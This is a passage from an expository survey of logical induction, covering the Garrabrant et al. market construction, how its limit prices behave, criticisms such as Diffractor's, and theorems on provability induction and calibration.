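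In the example with the published sentence, suppose the seller has a budget of 1 dollar and the market posts the exact fixed point every day. The seller loses 96 cents in the first 16 days and its last 4 cents on day 17. After that only the buyer remains, the price moves to 90 cents, and the buyer's order falls to zero. The buyer's total profit is 1 dollar, the seller's entire budget.

### Adding up every efficient trader

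TradingFirm needs a list that contains every efficiently computable trader. No general method can tell whether a given program runs in polynomial time, so Garrabrant and colleagues build the time limit into the list. They pair every program with every polynomial that has whole-number coefficients. On day n, TradingFirm runs the program for at most the number of steps the polynomial allows. If the program outputs a valid trading strategy in time, that strategy is the day's order, and otherwise there is no order. Every efficient trader appears on the list, paired with a polynomial large enough for it to finish in time.

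The kth trader on the list starts on day k, so TradingFirm runs at most n traders on day n. Missing the days before day k changes a trader's net worth by a finite amount, so it doesn't affect whether the trader exploits the market.

TradingFirm cannot know in advance how large a budget a good trader needs, so it includes each trader with every budget of 1, 2, 3, … dollars. It adds up all these versions with shrinking weights:

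TradingFirmₙ = Σₖ Σ_b 2^(−k−b) × Budgeterₙ(b, trader k).

Trader 1 with a budget of 1 dollar has a weight of 1/4, and trader 10 with a budget of 5 dollars has a weight of 1/32,768. The weights shrink faster than the budgets grow. If every version lost its whole budget, the firm would lose 2 dollars, which is the sum of b × 2^(−k−b) over all traders k and budgets b.

The sum over budgets has infinitely many terms, but it reduces to a finite calculation. For any day, a program can compute a number C that exceeds anything the trader could have lost by then. For budgets above C, Budgeter leaves the trader's order unchanged, so the remaining terms are all multiples of that order, and their weights add up to 2^(−k−C).

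### MarketMaker against TradingFirm

On day n, LIA goes through the following steps.

1. TradingFirm reads the prices of all earlier days and writes out its combined order, with the prices of day n as unknowns.
2. MarketMaker searches for prices at which this order gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world.
3. LIA posts those prices, and a price of 0 for every sentence that the order does not involve.

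In symbols, writing LIA with the subscript <n for the prices of all earlier days,

LIAₙ = MarketMakerₙ(TradingFirmₙ(LIA_<n), LIA_<n).

No efficient trader can exploit these prices. Suppose one did, and let it be the kth trader on the list. By the definition of exploitation, its losses are bounded, so for some budget b Budgeter never alters its trades. The firm's net worth is then at least 2^(−k−b) times this trader's net worth, minus the 2 dollars that all the other versions could lose between them. The trader's plausible net worth grows without limit, so the firm's does too. But MarketMaker sets the prices so that the firm never gains as much as a dollar in total, which is a contradiction. The argument works for any deductive process, so it proves the existence theorem.

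The two bounds in the proof also limit how much each trader can win. The firm gains less than 1 dollar and the other versions lose at most 2 dollars, so trader k with budget b can gain at most 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. This limit is $98,304 for trader 10 with a budget of 5 dollars, and more than 10³⁰¹ dollars for trader 1,000 with a budget of 1 dollar. A limit as large as the second satisfies the criterion but offers no protection over any practical length of time. A trader's place on the list works rather like a prior probability, because the market has most to lose from ignoring the patterns that traders near the top detect.

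Apart from whatever the traders calculate for themselves, a new theorem affects the prices only through Budgeter. MarketMaker tests its prices against every combination of truth values, including impossible ones, and does not use what the deductive process has published. Suppose that two traders each have a budget of $1, and that one has bought two shares of φ at 40 cents while the other has sold one share at that price. Before any proof, the buyer has only 20 cents left in worlds where φ is false, which restricts its further bets. Once the deductive process publishes φ, those worlds are ruled out, and in every remaining world the buyer has $2.20 to trade with and the seller has 40 cents. Prices then follow the buyer's formulas more closely than the seller's, on φ and on everything else the two trade.

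### What the search costs

The search for prices is infeasible in practice. If the combined order involves only 20 sentences, MarketMaker has to test each candidate table against 2²⁰ combinations of truth values, or about a million. With prices in whole cents, there are 101²⁰ candidate tables, or about 10⁴⁰. The search also grows over time, because the allowed gain halves every day, so prices soon need to be much finer than a cent, and new traders bring in new sentences.

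Garrabrant and colleagues give no formula for LIA's running time because it depends heavily on the order in which the program lists traders and fractions, and because they chose their definitions for clarity rather than speed. They call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes resources and cannot direct them to the sentences someone needs answered, because it works on whichever sentences the listed traders happen to trade. In their 2017 paper, they add that the mechanism by which prices change is not very transparent, which leaves room for a more principled account of how a single inference should alter a probability.

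A faster logical inductor could presumably exist, but there is a trade-off between the time it spends on each day's prices and the number of days the prices need to settle. Nobody had measured this trade-off when the theory appeared, and Garrabrant and colleagues list it as a source of open problems. They do prove that, for any logical inductor, no program can calculate in advance how long the price of each provable sentence will take to come close to 1.

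### Later versions

People have implemented the algorithm only on a small scale. Monastic Academy's *Logical induction in Python* is an open-source package that follows the published construction and favors simplicity over efficiency. At each update, the user supplies a trader and a newly observed sentence, so the package doesn't need the infinite list of traders. Its prices are therefore protected only against exploitation by traders that the user supplies.

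The package includes an example with two updates. After the first, "the sky is blue" has a price of 1 and "the sky is blue or the sky is green" has a price of 0, which violates the laws of probability as badly as any two prices can. After the second, the two prices have swapped. The criterion allows this, but the example suggests that a logical inductor's prices are unreliable in its first few days.

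Another line of work tries to rebuild logical induction with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. The oracle's answers must be consistent with the behaviour of programs that depend on them, so finding them is again a fixed-point problem. As part of this work, *Oracle Induction Proofs* limits the traders' running time with an explicit function instead of "some polynomial". The approach may clarify the theory, but it does not obviously reduce the computation needed to find the prices.

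Formal verification has become much easier since 2016, and the existence proof looks like a good candidate for it because it is short apart from Brouwer's theorem. The nearest finished work is on programs that read each other's source code before deciding whether to cooperate. Levine reports that Duclaux and colleagues have formalised the theory of such programs in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and that an automated pipeline writes the cooperation proofs for pairs of programs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) also presents a Lean formalisation, in which all results rest on ten trusted definitions. It attributes the cases it cannot settle to the open problem of whether a proof system can show, within a budget of k, that a given false sentence has no proof of length k or less.

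Logical induction does not appear to have a machine-checked proof yet. No practical algorithm has replaced the original one, and Levine's survey from September 2026 still presents the theory in its 2016 form.

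## What the prices become in the limit

A logical inductor can set absurd prices on any finite number of days, so its strongest guarantees are about the limit. The price of each sentence converges to a fixed value, and together these values satisfy the laws of probability.

### Every price settles

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that prices converge by showing how a trader could profit if a price did not. Suppose the price of φ never settles. Then, for some number p and margin ε, the price is below p − ε on infinitely many days and above p + ε on infinitely many others. If p is 50 cents and ε is 10 cents, the price keeps dropping below 40 cents and rising above 60. A trader buys one share when the price drops below 40 cents and sells it when the price rises above 60. Each round trip earns more than 20 cents, and the trader never risks more than the 40 cents it pays for a share. It makes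 infinitely many round trips, so it exploits the market.

The trader's program contains p and ε as constants, so it only has to read the posted prices, not predict their swings. Nobody has to know which constants are right, because the criterion covers every efficient trader, including the one with those constants.

The full proof has to deal with two complications. Orders must vary continuously with the price, so the real trader begins buying just below 45 cents and reaches a full share at 40, then sells in the same gradual way between 55 and 60. It must also limit its holdings. A trader that bought on every cheap day might buy 10 shares before the first rise, 100 before the second and 1,000 before the third. It would profit on each batch, but its possible loss would grow without limit, so it would not exploit the market. The trader in the proof therefore always holds between zero and one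 share. Its cash after n days is at least

(ε/2) × (number of shares traded so far) − p,

and the number of shares traded grows without limit because the holding keeps going from 0 to 1 and back.

Other ways of learning from proofs do not always converge. One is to start with a prior probability for every sentence and condition on each theorem as it appears. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* argues that someone who chooses which theorems to prove can push the resulting probabilities up and down. If A and B start out independent with probability 1/2 each, learning that A implies B rules out the cases in which A is true and B is false, so the probability of A falls to 1/3 and that of B rises to 2/3. Further independent consequences of A would lower its probability to 1/5, then 1/9, then 1/17, and theorems with A as their conclusion would raise it again. *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes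 a special prior that avoids the problem by keeping the probability of every unsettled sentence between fixed bounds. A logical inductor needs no special prior, because the ban on exploitation is enough to make its prices converge.

### The limit prices obey the laws of probability

The limit price of φ, written P∞(φ), is the value its price converges to. In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman showed that if numbers assigned to sentences meet three conditions, they form a probability distribution over all the consistent ways of making every sentence true or false. The limit prices meet these conditions, because any violation would let some trader keep making money.

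| Condition | Example of a violation | Daily trade | Gain per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A provable sentence has limit price 1 | φ is provable but settles at 90 cents | buy φ | 10 cents |
| A refutable sentence has limit price 0 | φ is refutable but settles at 10 cents | sell φ | 10 cents |
| If A and B provably exclude each other, the price of "A or B" is the sum of theirs | A settles at 40 cents, B at 30 and "A or B" at 60 | buy "A or B", sell A and sell B | 10 cents |

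The trader waits until the prices have almost settled and the deductive process has published the relevant theorem. From then on, each day's purchases and sales have the same combined value in every plausible world, so the trader risks nothing further.

It follows that P∞(A) ≤ P∞(B) whenever A provably implies B, so the limit prices are logically omniscient, which would be unreasonable to demand of a reasoner at any particular time. Omniscience in the limit is not very hard to achieve by itself, and Garrabrant and colleagues point out that an algorithm published by Abram Demski in 2012 already had it. A reasoner could be certain both that a program will output 0 and that it will output 1, correct itself only after running the program, and still be coherent in the limit.

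### Sentences that no proof settles

If Peano arithmetic can neither prove nor refute a sentence, its limit price lies strictly between 0 and 1. Garrabrant and colleagues call this property non-dogmatism. The proof adapts the earlier trader that bought one share a day of an undecidable sentence while its price halved. The adapted trader buys one share when the price falls below 50 cents, another when it falls below 25, another below 12.5, and so on, so it exploits the market if the price tends to 0 at any pace. A similar trader that sells as the price approaches a dollar rules out a limit of 1.

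Cromwell's rule is the advice to avoid probabilities of 0 and 1 except for logical truths and falsehoods. The statistician Dennis Lindley named it after Oliver Cromwell's plea to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". A Bayesian who breaks the rule can never recover, because conditioning does not change a probability of 0 or 1. A logical inductor may break it on a given day, for example by becoming certain that Euclid's fifth postulate follows from the first four, but it later corrects the mistake.

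The best-known undecidable sentence is the claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent, meaning that no proof from its axioms ends in a contradiction. Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. Assuming that the axioms are true of the ordinary numbers, it cannot refute the claim either, so the limit price is strictly between 0 and 1. Yet for any particular length, Peano arithmetic can prove by a finite search that no proof of at most that length ends in a contradiction, so the limit price of that sentence is 1. The axioms also allow interpretations that contain extra, "non-standard" numbers larger than every ordinary one, and in some of these an extra number plays the role of a proof of a contradiction. The price of the consistency claim stays below 1 because the deductive process never outputs anything that rules these interpretations out.

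Non-dogmatism about single sentences would not be enough for a theory with infinitely many axioms, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. If each axiom had an independent probability of one half, the probability that all of them hold would be zero. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for any consistent list of axioms that a program can generate, there is a positive number below which the limit price of the first n axioms taken together never falls, however large n is. They also relate the lower bound for a single sentence to its complexity:

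P∞(φ) ≥ C × 2^(−κ(φ)),

unless φ is refutable. Here κ(φ) is, roughly, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints φ, and C is a positive constant that may be extremely small.

### Conditioning on new axioms

Because the limit price of a consistent sentence is never zero, a reasoner can add that sentence as an assumption. The price of φ given ψ is the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ. Early prices can make this ratio greater than 1, so the definition caps it at 1. For example, if "φ and ψ" is priced at 12 cents on day 17 and ψ at 1 cent, the ratio is 12 and the price of φ given ψ is set to 1.

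The conditional prices form a logical inductor for the original axioms plus ψ, because a trader can reproduce a conditional bet with ordinary shares. Suppose a share of "φ and ψ" costs 30 cents and a share of ψ costs 50 cents, so φ given ψ costs 60 cents. Buying one share of "φ and ψ" and selling 0.6 of a share of ψ costs nothing overall.

| World | Gain |
|---|---|
| ψ true, φ true | 40 cents |
| ψ true, φ false | −60 cents |
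| ψ false | 0 |

This is the same as paying 60 cents for φ and getting the money back if ψ is false. So a trader that could exploit the conditional prices could also exploit the original market.

The result also holds when axioms are added one per day, so one can start with a logical inductor that assumes only logic and condition it on the axioms of Peano arithmetic. Conditioning an inductor for arithmetic on "Peano arithmetic is consistent" gives an inductor for a stronger theory. But conditioning on a refutable sentence leaves no plausible worlds, so every market meets the criterion trivially. The theorem therefore gives no information about what would follow if, say, Fermat's last theorem were false.

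### Comparison with Solomonoff's universal predictor

A logical inductor becomes a predictor of observations when it is conditioned on sentences that the axioms neither prove nor disprove. The standard ideal for predicting each bit of a sequence from the bits before it is the universal predictor that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg 2026) explains it as a weighted average of the forecasts of all computable predictors, with more weight on those that have done well so far.

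Sterkenburg measures performance by log loss, which is the sum over the sequence of −log of the probability the predictor gave to each bit that occurred. If predictor i starts with weight w(i), the mixture's total loss exceeds that of predictor i by at most −log w(i). With a weight of 1/1,024 and base-2 logarithms, the excess is at most 10 bits, however long the sequence.

However, the mixture is not computable. Sterkenburg traces this to a 1963 argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Given any computable predictor, one can generate a sequence by repeatedly computing its forecast for the next bit and choosing a bit to which it gives a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it, so no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence.

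Garrabrant and colleagues compare the limit prices with a version of Solomonoff's predictor called the universal semimeasure, M. A program can approximate the values of M from below, but they need not add up to 1. To make the comparison, they add symbols b₁, b₂, b₃, … to the language without any axioms about them. The limit price of a bit string such as 011 is then the limit price of "not b₁, and b₂, and b₃". For some positive constant C and every finite string σ,

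P∞(σ) > C × M(σ).

Over an entire sequence, the log loss of the limit prices P∞ exceeds that of Solomonoff's predictor M by at most log(1/C). No constant similarly bounds M's excess loss over P∞ on every string. One reason is that P∞ gives positive probability to the set of complete consistent extensions of Peano arithmetic, which are theories that extend it and settle every sentence without contradiction. M gives this set probability zero, since otherwise a randomised program could produce such an extension with positive probability, which is impossible. Conditioning M on one axiom of arithmetic after another therefore cannot replace a logical inductor, because the probability of the axioms so far would shrink to zero.

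Putnam's argument still applies. The limit prices are not computable, and any fixed rule that forecasts bit t from, say, the prices on day 2ᵗ is a computable predictor, so it fails on some computable sequence.

### Universal claims and their instances

The limit prices lack a property that Gaifman proposed and that seems desirable. As a reasoner sees more and more instances of a claim of the form "every number has property F", its belief in the claim should approach certainty. Logical inductors violate this for the claim that arithmetic is consistent, because every instance has a limit price of 1 but the claim itself has a limit price below 1.

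Will Sawin and Demski showed in July 2013 that any method of the same general kind must fail in this way, a result given in MIRI's *New report* (2014). If a computable method meets some modest coherence conditions and its probabilities for every true universal claim with checkable instances approach 1, it must assign arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short true sentences of the form "for every x there is a y". The twin prime conjecture has this form because it means that for every number there is a larger pair of twin primes.

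A self-referential sentence shows where the conflict comes from. Let S be the sentence "for every k, there is a day after day k on which this sentence's price is below 1/k", which means that the price of S gets arbitrarily close to zero.

1. Suppose S is false. Then for some k, the price of S is at least 1/k on every day after day k.
2. This is a universal claim, and anyone can check each instance by computing one day's price. A method that satisfies Gaifman's proposal becomes certain of it.
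3. The claim contradicts S, so a coherent method's price for S tends to 0. That is inconsistent with step 1.
4. So S is true, and its price comes as close to zero as one likes. A method whose prices converge ends up with a limit price of 0 for a true sentence.

A logical inductor avoids this outcome because non-dogmatism keeps the price of S above some positive level, which makes S false. But the inductor never becomes certain that the price will stay above that level, even though this is a true universal claim whose instances can each be checked. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore keep non-dogmatism and give up Gaifman's proposal.

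*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) examines a stronger requirement. For every property F that the language can express, the probability of "some number has property F" must equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability of "some number up to n has property F". The paper proves that the only coherent assignment to the sentences of arithmetic that meets this condition gives 1 to every truth and 0 to every falsehood. Arithmetic proves every true sentence of the simplest kind, so coherence gives those sentences probability 1. The condition then fixes the probabilities of more complex sentences, adding one quantifier ("every" or "some") at a time.

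Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. For any computable sequence of prices, some formula does describe the limit, so no such limit can satisfy the condition. Mercier and colleagues also show that the condition holds whenever the probabilities range only over interpretations that contain the ordinary numbers and nothing else. A reasoner whose probabilities are the limit of a computation must therefore give some probability to interpretations with non-standard numbers, as the limit prices do in the case of consistency.

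### A criticism of the limit prices

In 2018 the forum author Diffractor raised a different objection in *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*. Suppose a market posts the same prices every day, including prices for a tree of sentences that can't be proved or disproved. Level m of the tree has 2ᵐ sentences, exactly one of which is true. The prices at each level must add up to a dollar, since otherwise a trader could profit without risk. So at least one sentence at level m costs no more than 2⁻ᵐ dollars.

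A trader works through the tree one sentence a day. Each day it sells yesterday's shares for what it paid, since prices never change, and buys a dollar's worth of the next sentence. It never risks more than a dollar. At level 10, some sentence costs at most 1/1,024 of a dollar. On the day the trader holds that sentence, the trader's net worth is at least $1,023 in a world where the sentence is true. The highest plausible net worth grows without limit at deeper levels, so the trader exploits the market.

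A market that posted the limit prices every day would be of this kind, so the limit prices of a logical inductor fail the criterion that the inductor meets. Diffractor concluded that the criterion is too strong and that it constrains how prices approach their limit more than the limit itself. The trader makes large gains only along a path of successively lower-priced sentences. The limit prices give this path probability zero, and no program can generate it.

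Diffractor suggested two ways of weakening the criterion. One would count a trader's gains only if the worlds in which they grow without limit have positive probability. The other would require the trader's net worth to tend to infinity, whereas the trader above is usually a dollar down and only occasionally far ahead. A commenter on the post argued that the second change would not help. A different trader could buy a series of ever longer conjunctions, spending 2⁻ⁿ dollars on the nth, whose price is 2⁻ⁿ or less, and so own at least one share of each. If all the conjuncts were true, its gains would tend to infinity. The commenter also corrected Diffractor's example of a tree in arithmetic, which had some impossible branches, by replacing its sentences with self-referential ones.

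In a later discussion on the Alignment Forum, one participant called the result "pretty troubling". A defender of the theory replied that it was puzzling but far from damning. The defender said the result conflicts with the intuition that a reasoner moves towards maximal knowledge, but that logical inductors fit this intuition in another way, because they trust their later opinions more than their present ones.

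The defender also described unpublished work, mostly by Sam Eisenstat, on a weaker criterion that allows constant prices. A method that meets the weaker criterion for every deductive process also meets the original one, so the weaker criterion would add only methods tailored to particular deductive processes. If that is right, the choice between the criteria matters little, because the methods of interest are those that work for any deductive process. But the defender was recalling the theorem from memory, said it might need further assumptions, and had still not written it up when asked about it later. The criticism has little bearing on an agent that acts on a given day's prices, because such an agent never has the limit prices.

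### How much longer a reasoner would have to think

An agent on day n might want to know how far today's price is from its limit and how many more days it would take to get close. No program can compute that number of days for every provable sentence. To prove this, Garrabrant and colleagues first suppose that such a program f exists. Given a provable sentence φ and a margin ε, f(φ, ε) is a day after which the price of φ always exceeds 1 − ε. For other sentences, f may return any number. One could then decide whether any given sentence φ is provable by running two searches side by side.

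1. Search for a proof of φ. If one turns up, the answer is yes.
2. Search for a whole number b and a day n later than f(φ, 1/b) on which the price of φ is at most 1 − 1/b. If they turn up, the answer is no.

If φ is provable, the first search succeeds and the second cannot, by the assumption about f. If φ is not provable, the first search never succeeds. But by non-dogmatism the limit price is below 1, so for some b the price eventually stays below 1 − 1/b, and the second search succeeds. Together, the two searches would decide which sentences Peano arithmetic proves. No program can do this, so f cannot exist.

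Mercier and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a second way. They show that no program can approximate arbitrarily accurately a probability for every sentence that is 1 for theorems and adds up correctly for sentences that provably exclude each other. Such a program could be used to go through all sentences in order, marking each true or false so that the marks so far always have positive joint probability. The result would be a computable, complete and consistent extension of Peano arithmetic, which Gödel's theorem rules out. The limit prices meet both requirements, so they are not computable. It follows that no program can compute how long every price takes to come within a given distance of its limit, since such a program would make the limit prices computable.

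For some questions, a reasoner can still work out how long to wait. The time needed to calculate the 87,653rd digit of pi is predictable, so the reasoner can tell by which day the deductive process will have published the answer. With an open conjecture, the reasoner may not know whether a proof exists. If the price has stood at 70 cents for a thousand days, it could be near its limit or could still move to 0 or 1. The two results rule out a general guarantee, but a reasoner can still make estimates, and it can assign probabilities to its own later prices.

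Mercier and colleagues regard probabilities that a program can only approach in the limit as useless in practice, because one does not know at any finite stage how close the current value is, or even whether it is too high or too low. They contrast this with large-sample statistics, where scientists also rely on long-run results but have some guarantee of how quickly the error shrinks. The objection applies fully to a logical inductor's limit prices. They ask instead for a computable probability function that learns logical relations without knowing them all in advance. They do not discuss logical induction, but its daily prices are a candidate, since each is computable and none has to be consistent with a theorem that nobody has yet proved.

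## How prices improve before a proof arrives

A program can give every provable sentence the right limit price by starting all prices at 0 and raising a price to 1 when it finds a proof. But then no price changes until a proof arrives. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, the main appeal of a logical inductor is that its prices become reasonable long before the deductive process proves or disproves the sentences.

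### What "by day n" means

Suppose a fast program writes out an endless list of provable sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, and each takes ten times as long to prove as the one before. The deductive process publishes φ₁ on day 1, φ₂ on day 10, φ₃ on day 100 and so on. On day 20 it has published only φ₁ and φ₂, and it will not publish φ₂₀ until day 10¹⁹. The theorems in this section concern the price of the nth sentence on day n, such as the price of φ₂₀ on day 20.

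Let p₁, p₂, p₃, … be the values that the prices ought to have, which a fast program must also be able to write out. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a market assigns these values in a timely manner if, for every margin ε > 0, there is a day N such that

|Pₙ(φₙ) − pₙ| < ε for every n > N.

The definition doesn't limit how large N can be. The value pₙ can differ from the sentence's truth value. It is 1 for a list of theorems, but 0.1 for a list of claims about digits that no fast method can predict.

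Pairing the nth sentence with the nth day is somewhat arbitrary but loses little generality. The sentences φ₂, φ₄, φ₆, … also form a fast list, so a theorem about all such lists covers the price of φ₂ₙ on day n. The same goes for φ₁, φ₄, φ₉, φ₁₆, …, so the theorem also covers the price of the millionth sentence on day 1,000. If the limit prices of a list approach a sequence p₁, p₂, … that a fast program can write out, then for large n the price of φₙ stays near pₙ from day n onwards.

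### The program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2

Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a slow program, prg, that outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although Peano arithmetic cannot prove this in general. For each particular n, running the program on n gives a proof that prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2. Writing down that claim takes almost no time, however long the program runs.

"Logical Induction" proves a theorem about such lists, called provability induction. If a fast program writes out a list of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n tends to 1. If the listed sentences are refutable, the price tends to 0. So for every large enough n, the market is nearly certain on day n that prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2, even if the run takes until day 2ⁿ or far longer. But the limit price of the general claim, that prg outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, is below 1, because Peano arithmetic does not prove it.

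Suppose the theorem failed, and the price of φₙ on day n were below 90 cents on infinitely many days. A trader could buy one share on such a day, wait until the deductive process publishes the sentence, and then repeat. Each round earns at least 10 cents, and the trader holds at most one unresolved share at a time, so it never risks more than a dollar. The trader must write its orders quickly, but the deductive process may be slow to run, so the trader spends a limited number of steps each day checking whether its share has paid off. It eventually discovers every payoff, though sometimes late.

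This trader exploits the market, but slowly. If proofs appear on days 1, 10, 100 and so on, the trader might buy φ₂ on day 2, collect on day 10, then buy φ₁₀ and wait until day 1,000,000,000 to collect again. The proof of the sentence it buys that day appears on day 10^999,999,999, by which time the trader may have earned only 30 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues chose their traders to keep the proofs simple, and they point out that a cleverer trader would profit sooner. Still, the argument does little to limit the size of N.

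*Logical Induction* compares the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received many unproved formulas from Srinivasa Ramanujan. After checking enough of them, Hardy could reasonably trust a new one that he could not prove. In the theorem, the program that writes out the list plays the part of Ramanujan.

Provability induction does not settle how to price the claim that prg(n) = 0, because some claims of this form are true and others are false. But exactly one of the three claims that prg(n) is 0, 1 and 2 is true, so their prices on day n must add up to nearly a dollar for large n. If they were 50, 40 and 30 cents, a trader could sell one share of each for $1.20 and eventually owe exactly a dollar. In the same way, prices come to nearly satisfy any linear inequality between truth values that a fast program can write down. For example, if exactly three sentences in each group of seven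 are true, the prices in the nth group come to add up to about $3 by day n, even if nobody can yet tell which three are true.

### Prices cannot keep lagging behind their later values

Some patterns in the prices are not patterns in what is provable. Suppose that each sentence in a list will at some point reach a price of 10 cents, whatever happens to it afterwards. By a theorem called preemptive learning, the price of the nth sentence must then already be close to 10 cents or more on day n, for large n. In symbols,

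lim inf Pₙ(φₙ) = lim inf (max over m ≥ n of Pₘ(φₙ)).

The left side is the lowest level to which the day-n prices keep returning. The right side is the same quantity with each day-n price replaced by the highest price the sentence reaches from day n onwards (strictly, the supremum, since a price may approach a level without reaching it). A similar equation holds for the highest level to which the prices keep returning, with each day-n price replaced by the lowest price from day n onwards.

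If the price of the nth sentence on day n were 6 cents for infinitely many n, although every sentence's price later rose to 10 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy a share at 6 cents and sell it as the price approached 10. It would make nearly 4 cents each time, hold at most one share at once, and need no proofs. Because the profit comes from the price change, this strategy works just as well for sentences that turn out to be false.

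Preemptive learning rules out a market whose prices reliably settle, but consistently late. It does not guarantee that the prices are accurate, since they could in principle stay at 6 cents until the proofs arrived.

### Digits of pi at extreme positions

The Ackermann function, Ack, grows extremely fast. Ack(1,1) is 3, Ack(2,2) is 7 and Ack(3,3) is 61, but Ack(4,4) has more digits than anyone could write out. Consider the list whose nth sentence is "the Ack(n,n)th digit of pi is a 7". A long enough calculation would decide each of these short sentences, but after the first few, no one could carry it out. A sensible reasoner gives each later sentence a probability of about 10 percent.

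Garrabrant and colleagues call a list of decidable sentences pseudorandom with frequency p if the long-run share of true sentences is p in every infinite part of the list that a fast rule can select. The rule may use the market's prices, as long as its selections vary continuously with them, and it may select a sentence partially, with a weight between 0 and 1. Repeated tosses of a weighted coin would almost surely meet this definition. If a list meets it, the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to p.

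Suppose p is 10 cents and the day-n price is below 6 cents on infinitely many days. A trader starts buying when the price falls below 8 cents and buys a full share at 6 cents or below, but never holds more than one undecided share in total. Its orders are a continuous selection from the list, so by assumption about 10 percent of the shares it buys will pay a dollar. Once that proportion has settled to within one percentage point, the trader has paid at most 8 cents a share for shares worth at least 9 cents on average. After 1,000 shares it is at least 9 dollars ahead in every plausible world, even if its undecided shares are worthless. Provability induction is the special case in which p is one dollar, because any selection from a list of theorems contains only true sentences.

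The result assumes that no such rule can predict the digits of pi at these positions. It also applies only until the answer is known. Once the deductive process settles the digit, the price of the sentence goes to 0 or 1. If the digit is a 7, the price on day n was about 90 cents below its final value, but it was the right price for a reasoner who could not do the calculation.

### Calibration and a misleading record

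The theorems so far guarantee that the market eventually picks up real patterns, whereas calibration concerns whether the patterns in its prices are real. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 80 percent of the claims they consider 80 percent likely turn out to be true. For a logical inductor, suppose the nth sentence costs between 79 and 81 cents on infinitely many days. If the share of true sentences on those days converges, its limit is between 79 and 81 percent. If the limit were 70 percent instead, a trader could profit by selling shares at around 80 cents and owing 70 cents on average, provided it kept its stakes small enough that undecided shares never put more than a fixed sum at risk.

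Calibration alone is a weak virtue, because a forecaster can fake it. Someone whose 80 percent predictions come true too rarely can improve the record by also giving 80 percent to a few things they know to be certain. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a stronger property, unbiasedness. Let wᵢ be weights between 0 and 1 that a fast rule computes continuously from the price history and whose sum is infinite. With tᵢ equal to 1 if φᵢ is true and 0 if it is false, the average bias up to day n is

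Σ wᵢ (Pᵢ(φᵢ) − tᵢ) / Σ wᵢ.

This average comes arbitrarily close to 0 again and again, so if it converges, it converges to 0. The weights can pick out any subset that a fast rule can recognise. If a forecaster gave 80 percent to some statements that were certain, and a fast rule could separate them from the rest, averaging over only those statements would reveal the error.

Garrabrant and colleagues construct a list of sentences for which the average does not converge. The list is divided into clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 sentences and so on. All the sentences in the kth cluster are true if the Ack(k,k)th digit of pi is even, and all are false if it is odd. A reasoner who cannot predict these digits should price every sentence at 50 cents. Suppose the digits come out as in the second column.

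| Cluster | Digit | Sentences in cluster | Share of all sentences so far that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | even | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | odd | 10 | 9% |
| 3 | even | 100 | 91% |
| 4 | odd | 1,000 | 9% |
| 5 | odd | 10,000 | 1% |
| 6 | even | 100,000 | 90% |

Each cluster makes up about 90 percent of the list so far, so the latest digit almost entirely determines the score. A constant price of 50 percent looks far too low after cluster 6 and far too high after cluster 5. It matches the record only on the rare days when the running share crosses 50 percent.

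Garrabrant and colleagues relax their test of pseudorandomness to show that a logical inductor still reaches a price of 50 cents. The relaxed test considers only rules that put a limited total weight on the sentences priced between a given day and some much later day, by which the first answer may be known. Such a rule cannot treat 100,000 copies of one coin toss as 100,000 pieces of evidence. Traders face a similar limit. Anyone who bought a full share of every sentence in cluster 6 at 50 cents would stake $50,000 on a single digit, and the stake would grow tenfold with each cluster.

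The bias must also converge to 0, whatever the list is like, when a rule selects sentences so sparsely that a fast program can decide each one before the market has to price the next. The market then gets feedback in time to correct itself. In the clusters example, such a rule would pick one sentence and then skip ahead until someone could have computed its digit.

### What this means for one sentence

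These theorems all concern infinite lists, and none gives a rate. The previous section's result on uncomputable waiting times rules out a general formula for N. Even without that result, the theorems would be of little use for a single sentence, because provability induction implies only that the price of a theorem repeated every day tends to 1.

The theorems do not imply that the price of a particular sentence gets closer to the truth each day, and a good reasoner's prices often do not. Suppose that prg outputs 0, 1 and 2 equally often overall, but outputs 2 in 80 percent of the cases in which a faster program, helper, outputs 17. Before the market's prices reflect this connection, the claim that prg(n) = 2 is priced at 33 cents. Afterwards it is priced at 80 cents whenever helper(n) is 17. This moves the price towards the truth for 80 of every 100 such inputs and away from it for the other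 20, where the claim is false. The average squared distance between the price and the truth value on these inputs still falls from 0.38 to 0.16, so the additional computation improves the prices overall.

This matters for Levine's suggestion that a program could consult a logical inductor about whether an unfamiliar program will cooperate, before finding a proof either way. If it meets an endless series of programs that a fast method can generate, and all of them provably cooperate, then for all large enough n, the inductor's confidence that the nth program will cooperate will be close to 1 by day n. If it meets only one program, the theorems don't determine the inductor's confidence until a proof arrives.

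### The Riemann hypothesis

Garrabrant and colleagues open their paper with the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a conjecture for which people had a good deal of evidence but no proof. It concerns the zeta function, which carries information about how the prime numbers are distributed. As stated in Google DeepMind's *Riemann Hypothesis and its generalizations*, the hypothesis is that every zero of this function (an input at which it equals 0) has real part ½, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on.

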